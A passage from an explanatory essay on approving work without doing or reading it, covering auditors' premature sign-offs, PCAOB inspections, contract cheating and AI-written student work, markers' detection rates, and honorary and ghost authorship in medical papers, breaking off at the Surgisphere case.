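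Researchers have also surveyed auditors who were not under investigation, usually about premature sign-off, which means signing for an audit step before completing the checks it requires. This differs from a reviewer's unread approval because the auditor falsely claims to have done the work, not to have read it. But even a reviewer who reads a paper describing a check that never happened may find nothing wrong with it unless they repeat the check.

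Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed 409 auditors at the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms. Of these, 85% said they rarely or never signed off on audit steps before completing them. About 58% had done it at some point in their careers, though many of them may have done it only a few times. The most common reasons were a belief that the step wasn't essential and a lack of time. Senior staff were the most likely to do it, usually because they thought the risk was low.

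These auditors may often have been right that skipping the check carried little risk. An experienced auditor may recognise a pointless step, just as it can make sense to skip checking a draft that is almost certainly sound. But an auditor who skips a step for that reason can leave it unsigned and explain why. The next reviewer will take a signature to mean that the auditor did the check.

Auditors have good reason to understate how often they sign for checks they haven't done. Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing measured this understatement in *A comparative examination of auditor premature sign-offs* (1997) by comparing answers to direct questions with answers collected through randomised response. In this method, chance decides whether each person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one. The researcher sees the answer but doesn't know which question it belongs to, so an honest answer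 doesn't incriminate the person who gives it.

The researcher can still recover the average for the group. Let p be the chance of getting the sensitive question, s the average answer to it, and u the average answer to the harmless question, which the researcher knows or estimates separately. The average of all the answers, m, is then

m = p·s + (1 − p)·u

and solving for s gives

s = (m − (1 − p)·u) / p

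Suppose 70% of people get the sensitive question (p = 0.7), the harmless one has an average answer of 3, and all the answers together average 7.9 (m = 7.9). Then the average answer to the sensitive question is s = (7.9 − 0.3 × 3) / 0.7 = 10. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by p magnifies any sampling error in m.

With this method, auditors reported an average of almost ten premature sign-offs each over a year, significantly more than those who were asked directly. The study also found that 78% of the auditors had signed off prematurely at least once in the previous year, compared with Raghunathan's 58% over a whole career.

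Ten a year is more than "rarely" suggests, but it may be a small share of what an auditor signs. The Deloitte partner backdated 161 sign-offs on one audit. If an auditor with several clients signs 500 to 1,000 papers a year, ten would be 1–2% of them. An average can also hide a minority who do it constantly.

*The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) examines the pressures behind the habit through a survey of auditors at all levels of Britain's Big Four firms. Its findings include box-ticking and work done in personal time. It also covers under-reporting, in which auditors do the work but don't record all the hours it took. Recorded hours are therefore a poor guide to whether someone had time to read a file, since the true time may be longer.

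Experiments and interviews cited in *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* suggest that false sign-off persists partly because firms are too lenient when they discover it. The two Deloitte partners who corrected only their own teams fit that explanation.

### A quality reviewer with 118 clients

Auditors at Marcum were extremely short of time. In 2020 and 2021 the firm audited more than 400 of the roughly 860 SPACs that went public in the United States. A SPAC is a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business. The PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2023) reports that in 2021 one engagement partner was responsible for 75 public-company clients, and one quality reviewer for 118.

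From January to March 2021, the engagement partner billed clients for nearly 80 hours a week. In several weeks the partner worked about 100 hours between Monday and Friday, which left about four hours a day for sleep and everything else. The quality reviewer billed 117% of normal hours in January, 161% in February and 175% in March, a total of about 780 hours. If all 118 clients needed a review that quarter, the reviewer had about six and a half hours for each.

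That is far longer than Stephan's minute, and a SPAC that has not yet bought anything has fairly simple accounts. The workload alone therefore does not prove that files went unread. But many clients needed more than one piece of work, and people working such hours are likely to miss things even when they read the files.

SEC staff examined 28 of Marcum's SPAC audit files and found late or missing sign-offs in every one. About a third of the sign-offs that Marcum required from quality reviewers came after it had issued its opinion, or never came. Many people signed only when the team archived the file, about 45 days or more after the opinion, often with time-stamps in quick succession. At least 10% of the quality reviewers' sign-offs came before the engagement partner had signed the same paper.

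As at Deloitte, someone who clicked late may still have read the work earlier. But Marcum also required managers, partners and quality reviewers to sign a routing slip before publication, confirming that all the reviews were complete. In the SPAC practice, up to half of these slips lacked at least one signature when the opinion came out. Some people signed afterwards and wrote in the date of the opinion by hand. These late signatures could not have stopped a faulty opinion from going out, whatever the signers had read.

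Marcum's treatment of warrants, which give investors the right to buy shares later, shows how hard it is to separate unread work from misjudged work. In more than 60% of the 28 files, the quality reviewer had not signed Marcum's memo on the subject. The PCAOB says 164 of the firm's current and former SPAC clients restated their accounts because of errors over warrants and redeemable shares. But the template for the memo allowed only one conclusion, that the warrants counted as equity, so a reviewer could have read the memo closely and agreed with it.

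In early February 2021 a partner told Marcum's leaders that managers were working more than 90 hours a week and that many were at breaking point. The firm took on 114 new SPAC clients that month and another 159 in March. It also missed the deadline for 63 of the forms that identify the partner in charge of each audit.

Marcum agreed to pay $10 million to the SEC (2023) and $3 million to the PCAOB. The PCAOB also required it to hire an independent consultant and a chief quality officer. Bloomberg Law reports a similar workload at another firm, Withum, where a partner billed 220% of normal hours in one month.

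### What the regulator finds when it checks again

Each year the PCAOB selects finished audits from the largest firms, and its inspectors read parts of the files to decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors re-perform the review but not the audit, working from the auditor's file and the company's public statements without direct access to the company's books or managers.

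The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, is that the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes three such deficiencies among the 64 audits it reviewed at Deloitte's American firm. In one, Deloitte relied on a client's own report to test its customer discounts, but did not test whether the report was accurate. All four signers could have read that working paper and thought the evidence was good enough.

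A deficiency therefore doesn't prove that anyone failed to read the file or, as the PCAOB points out, that the accounts were wrong. None of Deloitte's three cases led the client to restate its accounts or Deloitte to change its opinion. A file without deficiencies may also have gone unread, if the people who prepared it did their work well.

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the percentage with deficiencies is not an estimate for all of a firm's work. At Deloitte, they chose 48 of the 64 audits by risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48. The absence of deficiencies in the random group is encouraging but weak evidence, because a firm with deficiencies in 22% of its audits would have about a 5% chance of having none in 12 random inspections.

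Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

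The years are those of the inspections. The audits inspected in 2025 mostly covered accounts for 2024.

### Better audits or a softer inspector

The firms say their audits improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5% rate resulted directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte credited a "human-led, AI-powered approach". Both firms have an interest in that explanation, and neither statement includes evidence that these changes caused the fall.

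George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate for 2025 would have been 14–17%, not 8%. He puts the odds that random variation produced the fall from 2024 at one in 14,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the fall could still reflect a change in the audits, in the inspectors' methods or in their willingness to criticise.

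Kramer suspects the last of these. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but not of this much larger one. It had also dated all four of the previous year's reports the same day, while the dates of the new ones spanned about nine weeks. He thinks some firms may have challenged findings in the drafts and persuaded the board to remove them. He admits this is speculation, because the process is confidential.

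If the board did remove findings from the drafts, that probably doesn't account for the whole fall in the rate. The rate was already falling before the new chair took office in February 2026, and Ho and Flook say that preliminary findings had pointed to further improvement the year before. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, but inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of their audits, so the PCAOB had not stopped criticising firms altogether.

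The PCAOB warns that results from different years are not necessarily comparable, because the mix of audits changes. At Deloitte the mix looks similar. Inspectors chose as many audits by risk in 2025 as in 2024, and as many at random. They also looked at revenue, where auditors often go wrong, in 51 audits in 2025, up from 43 in 2024. This is evidence against the idea that they simply examined less, though they may still have become more forgiving about what they found.

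Some of the improvement is probably real, since the combined rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% in the year before the disputed one. It is much less certain that the Big Four's audits improved enough to bring the rate down to 8%. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would help settle this. The drafts are confidential, but the firms may discuss them with their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the auditors. Kramer urges those committees to ask which findings disappeared and why.

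## Students who hand in bought or generated work

An audit partner may sign for checks that other people carried out, but students have to do the work themselves, because employers use their grades to judge what they can do. Universities commonly ask students to declare, with a signature or a tick-box, that the work they submit is their own. If somebody else wrote the essay, the declaration is false even if the student read every line.

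Contract cheating means getting someone else to do academic work and then handing it in. The supplier may be an essay mill, a company that writes assignments to order. Some researchers also count unpaid help from friends and relatives, which greatly changes estimates of how common contract cheating is.

### What students admit to

*Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018) cites one of the highest estimates, from a 2018 review by Newton. Of the 54,514 students in the review's 71 survey samples, which go back to 1978, 3.52% admitted to paying someone to do an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%.

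Nine of the ten samples with the highest rates date from 2009 or later, and splitting the data into two groups gives a rise in each, so the rise does not depend on a few odd surveys. But splitting the data can't remove a bias that runs through all of it. About 70% of the samples consisted of whoever chose to respond. Where the response rate is known, fewer than 6% of the students invited took part. More than half of the samples were collected without a clear promise of anonymity.

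These weaknesses probably make most of the figures too low, since students who cheat have good reason to ignore a survey about cheating. They do not explain why the figures rose, but a change in where the surveys took place might. Most of the larger studies came from North America, while the more recent ones, including those with high rates, came from elsewhere. Students also became more likely to admit to other kinds of cheating, so they may have been cheating more in general or admitting it more often.

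The questions also varied, with some covering a student's whole time at university and others the past year. In 19 samples, the question covered work that students had "obtained" as well as work they had bought, but the rates in these samples did not differ significantly from the rest, so that ambiguity is unlikely to explain the rise. Contract cheating may well have become more common, but 15.7% is a poor estimate of how common it is.

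A much larger survey from the same period gave far lower figures. *Contract cheating* (Bretag, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports answers collected in late 2016 from 14,086 students at eight Australian universities. Of these students, 5.78% admitted to at least one of five kinds of cheating, most commonly helping someone else in an exam. Only 2.2% had obtained an assignment to hand in. Of the 286 who answered a further question about this, 196 had submitted the work, which suggests a rate of about 1.5% among all students. Only 38 of the 286 had paid for the work, or about 0.3% of all students. The response rate was 4.38%, so these figures may also be too low.

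Many students who cheat this way do it again. In another set of surveys covering 1,378 students, 3.5% had ever engaged in contract cheating. Of those, 62.5% (about 30 of 48) had done so more than once, though with so few students the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 75%. Bretag and colleagues found that 21% of students who had obtained assignments had done so at least three times. The two results may be compatible, because Bretag and colleagues grouped students who had done it once with those who had done it twice.

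### Rewarding truthful answers

Auditors admitted to more premature sign-offs when the survey method hid which question each had answered. *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* (Curtis, 2021) describes a different way to encourage honesty, which Curtis and his colleagues tried on 4,098 Australian students. The researchers gave money to charity for each participant and told half the students that more truthful answers would earn more for the charity they had chosen.

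The researchers had no way to check the answers, so they scored them with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021) explains that an answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. In its simplest form, the score for an answer is

score = log(x / y)

where x is the share of students who gave that answer and y is the share that students predicted, on average. Suppose students predict that 3% will admit to buying an essay, and 6% do. A "yes" then scores log(6/3), or about 0.7, and a "no" scores log(94/97), or about −0.03.

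The method relies on the fact that people who have done something tend to think it is more common than other people do. A student who has bought an essay should therefore expect other students to underestimate how many people have, which makes an honest "yes" the better choice. Few students probably worked this out, so the promise of a larger donation may have produced most of the effect. It could also have led some students to confess falsely, if they assumed a confession would look more truthful.

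With the incentive, two and a half times as many students admitted to submitting an assignment they had bought. The incentive made little difference to how many admitted to submitting ready-made work from a file-sharing site. Curtis told Times Higher Education that students seem to find using file-sharing sites more acceptable, which would give them less reason to hide it.

The researchers' final estimates were that 8% of students had submitted work they paid someone to write, and 11% had submitted ready-made work. These estimates rely partly on students' guesses about how many of their peers cheat and how many cheats would admit it. If 2% of students admit to buying work in an ordinary survey, the incentive raises that to about 5%, and the guesses add the other three points. The 5% is better supported, because students know whether they bought work but may know little about what other students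 do.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 71 pooled samples, 1978–2016 | Paid for an assignment, or in some samples obtained one | 3.5% |
| The same review, samples from 2014 on | The same | 15.7% |
| Bretag and colleagues | Any of five kinds of cheating | 5.8% |
| Bretag and colleagues | Obtained an assignment to hand in | 2.2% |
| Bretag and colleagues | Obtained one and handed it in | About 1.5% |
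| Bretag and colleagues | Obtained one and money changed hands | About 0.3% |
| Curtis | Handed in work they paid someone to write, adjusted for dishonest answers | 8% |
| Curtis | Handed in ready-made work, adjusted in the same way | 11% |

In the survey by Bretag and colleagues alone, the share of students who cheat varies almost twentyfold depending on the definition. Readers can therefore learn little from a headline about that share unless they also know what the researchers counted.

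Curtis estimates that universities fail to catch more than 95% of these students. Australia had already outlawed the companies that provide the service, but among students surveyed without an incentive to answer truthfully, about as many admitted to cheating as in surveys from before the pandemic.

### Whether students read what they submit

None of these surveys measured whether students read the work they handed in. Bretag and colleagues asked those who had cheated how often they did it, who helped them, and whether anyone caught or punished them. Ninety students obtained an assignment but did not submit it. Some may have read it and decided it was not good enough, but others may have been too afraid to hand it in.

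Students have a better reason to read than the bank employees did, since they can lose marks for mistakes. Guidance from Deakin University (2018) lists faults, such as missing tables, that a student could catch by comparing a bought essay with the instructions. In one assignment that called for psychological theories of development, the essay mills used medical ones. Deakin's researchers bought the essays for their own experiments, so the faults may only show what essay mills sell. Similar faults in work that students had submitted would be good evidence that the students had approved it without reading it.

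Surveys about AI are a little more relevant to the question. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 12% had at some point put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that. It also found that 25% had edited AI-generated text before including it.

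The rise from 8% to 12% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, but reports differ on the earlier figure. Freeman (2025) gave it as 18%, not 8%, in the institute's summary of the 2025 survey. Stephenson and Armstrong give 18% as that year's figure for text that students had generated and then edited with a digital tool, so Freeman may have mixed up the two answers.

The 12% includes any student who once pasted in a single sentence. YouGov asked more narrowly about whole pieces of graded work and found that 3% of students had submitted one made entirely by AI without editing it, and 8% had done so after editing. The poll covered 1,027 students in June and July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025).

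The 3% is the closest of these figures to a rate of unread approval. It could be too high, because some students may read a generated essay carefully and find nothing to change, or too low, because others may rewrite the introduction, leave the rest unread and still count as having edited it.

Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) describes a finance student with an average mark of 80% who used AI as much as possible for subjects he or she disliked. The student said, "my human contribution is just checking against potential hallucinations" and other faults that might lower the grade, so this student apparently inspected the work but didn't write it. By contrast, a computing student described doing an assignment "on autopilot" and rated his confidence in explaining it at four or five, "if I'm being generous".

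In Wonkhe's survey of 1,055 students, 38% said they sometimes submitted work they could not fully explain without going back to their sources. They may still have read it. People forget arguments they wrote themselves, and one student recalled that even before AI, some classmates could not explain their own essays.

### How well markers spot bought work

A marker who grades an essay is a second signer, vouching for the quality of the work. Universities also expect markers to report work they suspect the student did not write. Researchers can test whether markers notice such work by buying essays and mixing them with essays that students wrote themselves.

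Markers are bad at detecting bought work when they have not been warned to look for it. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* describes two studies of unwarned markers, one using 26 bought history assignments and the other using two bought assignments graded by ten markers. The markers detected none of the bought work, and most of the history assignments passed.

Markers do much better when they know some of the work is bought. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought. The markers caught 62% of the bought work and wrongly suspected 4% of the real work.

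*Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* extended the test to 15 markers in four subjects. Before training, the markers caught 58% of the bought assignments and wrongly suspected 17% of the real ones. They then attended a three-hour workshop, where they discussed some of the assignments that had fooled them most often and learned which were bought. On a new batch, they caught 82% and wrongly suspected 13%.

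These markers were looking for bought work, so their catch rates estimate d, the chance that someone who inspects an item notices what is wrong with it. Even after training, they missed nearly one bought assignment in five. Better essays might be harder to spot, since Dawson says the bought assignments were of very low quality in *Don't believe Good Morning America*, a blog post from CRADLE, his research centre at Deakin.

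The workshop may not have caused all of the improvement. There was no comparison group, so the markers may have improved through practice, or the second batch may have been easier. The two marketing markers went from catching a third of the bought work to all of it, which accounts for more than a third of the overall gain. Without them, the catch rate still rose from about 62% to 79%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in an ordinary class. In the experiment 30% of the assignments were bought, and after training 73% of the markers' suspicions were correct. If only 2% of students in a class of 500 handed in bought work, markers with the same accuracy would catch about eight of those ten students but would also suspect 64 honest ones, so only about one suspicion in nine would be correct. Markers who knew that bought work was rare would probably suspect fewer people, but they would then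 catch less of it.

### AI answers in a real exam

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on markers who did not know they were being tested. In the summer of 2023, the researchers set up accounts for 33 fake students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 answers to five online psychology exams. Real students submitted 1,134. GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, wrote the fake students' answers, and the researchers left the text almost unchanged.

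Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-written scripts (about 6%) for any kind of concern, and mentioned AI in only two. With so few scripts, the true flagging rate could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Markers also flag some honest work, and if they flagged 6% of the real scripts too, the four flags would not show any ability to recognise AI.

The markers evidently read enough of the scripts to recognise good answers, but they failed to notice that AI had written some of them. If they had graded without reading, the AI and student answers should have received similar marks. Instead, the AI answers scored on average about half a degree class higher, and only 16% of students did better than the typical AI answer in their exam. The exception was a final-year module, where the AI answers did worse than most students', but there were only three AI answers in that module.

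A second reader gave little protection. Moderators at Reading checked a random selection of scripts, plus any that had failed or that the first marker had flagged. An AI script with a good mark and no flag therefore reached a moderator only by chance.

Nearly all of the markers knew that students might use AI, and some had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* suggests that academics may hesitate to flag such work because it is hard to verify. The 6% therefore measures how often markers acted on a suspicion, and they may have had others they did not report.

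In a related study that the Open University ran in 2024, 43 markers graded 944 scripts and flagged any they thought AI had written, according to *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* by NCFE, the education charity that paid for the study. The markers knew what to look for, so the study does not replicate the Reading test. AI passed 58 of the 59 questions. Training again helped markers catch more AI answers, except at the lowest level of study, but this time they also wrongly suspected more students.

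The researchers found the typical signs of AI writing in students' own work too, especially that of weaker students, which may explain the extra false alarms. A marker who learns to look for those signs will suspect those students more often. One of the researchers, Jonquil Lowe, concluded in a statement from The Open University that trying to detect misuse of AI "is not effective", and recommended designing better questions instead.

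### Asking students to explain their work

Lawyers questioned Stephan and Cottrell and found out how little they had checked. A university can similarly question a student about an essay in an oral exam, which British universities call a viva. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* recommends vivas or similar methods when a marker suspects contract cheating, because suspicion alone may not be enough to prove it.

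Many universities have added a form for students to declare how they used AI. Wonkhe concludes that these forms penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users. Students' accounts are reasonable evidence for the first claim but can't establish the second. Still, a student willing to sign a false declaration of authorship will probably also lie about AI use on the form.

Questioning students about their work seems more promising. Students told Wonkhe that they used AI to test themselves and check their reasoning when they expected to explain their work in person, and were more likely to let it do the work when they didn't. This evidence is limited because the students were describing their own behaviour, and the focus groups consisted of student representatives, who may be more conscientious than most.

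A viva tests whether a student understands the work, which is not quite the same as having written or read it. A student who buys an essay and studies it the night before may answer well, which assures the university that the student read the essay but not that they wrote it.

Honest students can also do badly when questioned about their work. Those in Wonkhe's focus groups usually remembered their main argument but were less sure of the reasoning behind it, and rarely remembered the exact wording. An examiner who treats every hesitant answer as proof of cheating would accuse many students who wrote their own work. Letting students bring the essay and their sources would reduce that risk.

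Students whose first language is not English may find a viva especially hard. They were also three times as likely as other students to admit to contract cheating in Curtis's study, so examiners may be tempted to treat poor spoken English as a sign of guilt.

The other difficulty is the time questioning takes. The largest exam in the Reading test had 295 real submissions. Questioning every student for 15 minutes would take one examiner about 74 hours, while questioning a random tenth of them would take about seven and a half. With random selection, a student who bought one essay would have a 10% chance of having to explain it, and a student who bought three would have a 27% chance of having to explain at least one. If the university chose the names only after the deadline, every student would have some reason to read each essay before submitting it.

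## Medical papers signed by people who did not write them

A student who signs for an essay claims to have written it, but the author of a medical paper need not have written a word. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out the best-known rules, which come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. They reserve authorship for people who meet all four of these conditions:

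- They contributed substantially to designing the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
- They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
- They approved the final version.
- They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, so that somebody will investigate any question about its accuracy.

Authors sign off on a paper when they approve its final version, and any author who did not help draft it must at least have inspected it. Authors should also know which colleague is responsible for each part and be confident in the integrity of those contributions, but they do not have to repeat one another's work.

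An honorary author is named on a paper without having contributed enough to answer for it, such as a department head who only supervised the group in a general way. A ghost author wrote or shaped a paper but is not named on it. Under the ICMJE rules, someone who only helped with the writing should appear in the acknowledgements, so a hired writer becomes a ghost when the paper doesn't mention them. The rules also exclude chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work, so the human authors must disclose any use of a chatbot and carefully review what it wrote.

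### How common honorary authors are

Wislar and colleagues (2011) surveyed corresponding authors for 896 articles published in six leading medical journals in 2008, and about 70% replied. HealthDay's *Ghost authorship prevalent in about one fifth of articles* reports that 21% of the articles had an honorary author, a ghost author or both. *Honorary and ghost authorship* (Baskin and Gross, 2011) gives the figure for 1996 as 29%.

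Most of the improvement was in ghost authorship. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) reports that the share of articles with ghost authors fell from 11.5% to 7.9%, while the share with honorary authors barely changed, from 19.3% to 17.6%. In reports of original research, honorary authorship rose from 16.3% to 25%, according to Times Higher Education's *Phantom and parasitical menaces*. As with other surveys of misconduct, the true rates may be higher.

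Medical writers have less reason to hide ghostwriting. In a survey of members of the American and European writers' associations, 42% of their contributions in 2008 went unacknowledged, down from 62% in 2005. The Scholarly Kitchen presented the 42% as the rate of ghostwriting, but a reader pointed out that it was a share of professional writers' contributions, not of all papers. If professional writers worked on a tenth of all papers, about 4% of papers would have an unacknowledged writer. The reader knew of no estimate of the actual share they work on.

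Surveys differ in how often researchers admit to adding honorary authors. In one survey, reported in *Honorary authorship in biomedical journals*, Al-Herz, Haider and colleagues (2014) found that 33.4% of 1,246 corresponding authors admitted adding people who did not deserve authorship. The most common reason was to compliment someone, followed by avoiding conflict at work and helping to get the paper accepted. In hindsight, 75% said they would remove the undeserving names.

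Only 15.75% of the people invited to take the survey responded, so the 33.4% is a weak estimate for researchers in general. The rate among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of the nonrespondents had added an honorary author, and about 90% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the survey alone where the true rate falls between them.

*Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent estimate. It pooled 19 surveys in which researchers answered questions about one particular paper, not their whole careers. Among researchers given no authorship criteria, 26% thought a co-author had not contributed enough to be listed. Among those referred to the ICMJE criteria, 18% thought so. When researchers instead listed what their co-authors had done and the survey teams compared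 the lists with the criteria, 51% of the papers had an honorary author.

The gap between 18% and 51% suggests that many researchers think some colleagues who don't qualify for authorship under the rules still deserve it. This is partly a dispute about the rules. Only 16% of first authors admitted adding an honorary author, but this figure comes from two surveys, one of which had a 7% response rate. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated the certainty of all these pooled estimates as low or very low.

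### Whether honorary authors read the paper

An honorary author may have read the whole paper. The surveys behind the 51% figure counted co-authors as honorary if they had only reviewed the manuscript, because the rules also require a contribution to the research.

*Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine* reports that 201 of about 480 researchers (41.9%) had a co-author whose contributions fell short of the rules for authorship. In 165 of those 201 cases, the co-author's tasks included reviewing the manuscript. In the other 36 (7.5% of the total), no such co-author was reported to have reviewed it. This is only a rough guide to unread approval, because a paper can have several honorary authors, only some of whom read it, and "reviewing" may have meant a quick look.

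The people most likely to have approved a paper without reading it are those who did no other work on it. *And the credit goes to …* identified 134 honorary authors who had contributed nothing, in a survey covering about 1,880 social science papers. They may still have read the paper before it was submitted, and the colleague who answered the survey may not have known.

Some departments make unread approval easy by listing a senior member as an author on every paper. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* pooled ten surveys and found that 20% of researchers reported this practice. About half of the researchers thought it was never or rarely justified. In the orthopaedics survey, the odds of having an honorary author under the ICMJE rules were about five times as high where the practice existed. A department head who is listed automatically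 has little need to read the paper, though a conscientious one may still do so.

Some authors do the reverse, working on a paper without reporting that they approved it. In one of the surveys that Meursinge Reynders and colleagues reviewed, 48 of 666 first authors did not report approving the final version, but only one of the 666 had neither drafted nor revised the article. Nearly all of those 48 must therefore have read at least part of the text. They may have skipped the approval, or perhaps just forgot to tick a box.

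### How Wyeth's papers got their authors

More than 14,000 people sued the drug company Wyeth over breast cancer that developed while they were taking Prempro, one of its hormone therapies for menopause. About 1,500 documents from the litigation became public after the journal PLoS Medicine and The New York Times intervened. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) used them to reconstruct how Wyeth and a hired writing company, DesignWrite, produced papers for academics to sign. She had been a paid expert witness in the litigation.

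The usual steps were as follows:

1. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to discuss the publication plan and draft outlines. DesignWrite helped to choose journals and recruit authors.
2. DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
3. DesignWrite worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft, which it sent to the academic once Wyeth had approved it.
4. DesignWrite added the academic's comments, if there were any.
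5. DesignWrite helped to submit the paper and also answered the journal's reviewers.

The company decided what a paper should say before an academic received the full draft. At a planning meeting in 2000, for example, somebody suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two types of hormone in Prempro, cause breast cancer. The writer's instructions included reasons why progestins might not be responsible. The paper appeared under Eden's name in 2003 and called the evidence inconsistent, a year after a large trial showed that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

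Some academics changed the drafts a good deal. One co-author, Leiblum, asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer". A DesignWrite employee had told her that its writers would be like her postdocs and that she would have complete editorial control. Leiblum found many factual errors in the material she received, and thought it put too much weight on hormones and too little on relationships. She refused to be an author until DesignWrite made her many changes.

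Leiblum clearly checked the work before approving it. Yet the published review linked the loss of oestrogen to problems with mood, sleep and self-esteem, which suited Wyeth's plan to promote hormone therapy as improving quality of life. She may have agreed with that link. Wyeth generally accepted changes that left the marketing message intact. When another author asked to shorten a paper on bone loss, people at a planning meeting agreed on condition that the paper still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention.

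Other academics simply signed off, and it is unclear how many had read the draft. Reading it would not necessarily have revealed a mistake, because many of the papers relied on real studies and misled through emphasis, for instance by stressing that the evidence on breast cancer was inconsistent. An expert who already believed in the treatment could have found nothing to correct.

Students who use essay mills pay for their essays, but Wyeth paid for these papers and the academics who signed them paid nothing. DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article, and later $25,000. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics received money for signing. They gained a publication for much less work than writing one, and Times Higher Education lists extra papers on a CV and company fees among the main attractions for such authors.

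Fugh-Berman concludes that marketing messages in respected journals almost certainly led many women to take hormone therapy they did not medically need. That seems likely, although doctors were already prescribing oestrogen to millions of healthy women in the early 1970s, long before DesignWrite's campaign.

### What disclosure and contribution statements changed

Wyeth's funding was sometimes disclosed. The company paid $413,140.60 for a meeting on breast health and the resulting journal supplement, which went to 128,000 doctors. The supplement acknowledged a grant from Wyeth and described the opinions as those of the authors. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had drafted the articles for $25,000 each.

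After hired writers turned out to have written several studies, the journal Neurology tightened its rules to require that a paper name as an author any paid writer who produced the first draft or answered the reviewers' comments. Under that rule, DesignWrite's writers would have appeared on the byline. The rule depends on somebody telling the journal about the writer, and Baskin and Gross, who edited Neurology, admit that editors are unlikely to have the resources to check every claim. It could still help an honest author. One of Wyeth's academics tried and failed to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author, and a firm requirement from the journal would have made the request harder to refuse.

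Many journals now publish a statement of what each author contributed. *Authorship criteria and disclosure of contributions* (2004) compared these statements in three leading journals and counted the authors who fell short of the ICMJE's requirements for research and writing:

| Journal | How authors reported their contributions | Authors who fell short | Articles with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
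| Annals of Internal Medicine | Chose from a coded list | 21.5% | 60% |
| BMJ | Used their own words | 9.5% | 21% |
| JAMA | Filled in a checklist with instructions on what qualifies | 0.5% | 4% |

Honorary authors were probably not 40 times as common in Annals as in JAMA, since both are leading general medical journals. JAMA's instructions may have persuaded some researchers to drop undeserving names, but they also showed everyone else which boxes to tick to qualify as an author. The confidential survey by Wislar and colleagues supports the box-ticking explanation, because journals that required contribution statements had no fewer honorary and ghost authors than journals that did not.

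In *Prevalence of Honorary Authorship According to Different Authorship Recommendations*, Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and colleagues examined the contribution statements of 629,046 authors in PLOS journals from 2017 to 2021. They found that 34.8% did not meet the ICMJE criteria, but only 3.6% failed to meet similar rules for all the sciences, which do not require authors to draft or revise the paper. Roughly three authors in ten had therefore reported doing research but no writing or revising. The statements cannot show which of them read the manuscript and had nothing to add and which, if any, never opened it, because the standard list of contributions has no entry for approving the final version.

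Honorary authorship seems to have declined a little. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues found that the rate based on listed contributions fell by 1.3% a year between 2011 and 2021, though the fall could plausibly have been close to zero. Nothing links the decline to contribution statements in particular, and researchers may have learned which answers qualify them as authors. The evidence that ghostwriting fell is somewhat stronger, at least up to 2008, because authors and medical writers separately reported less of it. It is unclear how much of that fall was due to disclosure rules.

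### Data that the co-authors had not seen

In May 2020 The Lancet published a study that linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to more deaths and irregular heartbeats among hospital patients with COVID-19. The data came from a private company, Surgisphere, whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. The World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine part of a large international trial, and the British medicines regulator told the organisers of another trial to suspend recruitment too.

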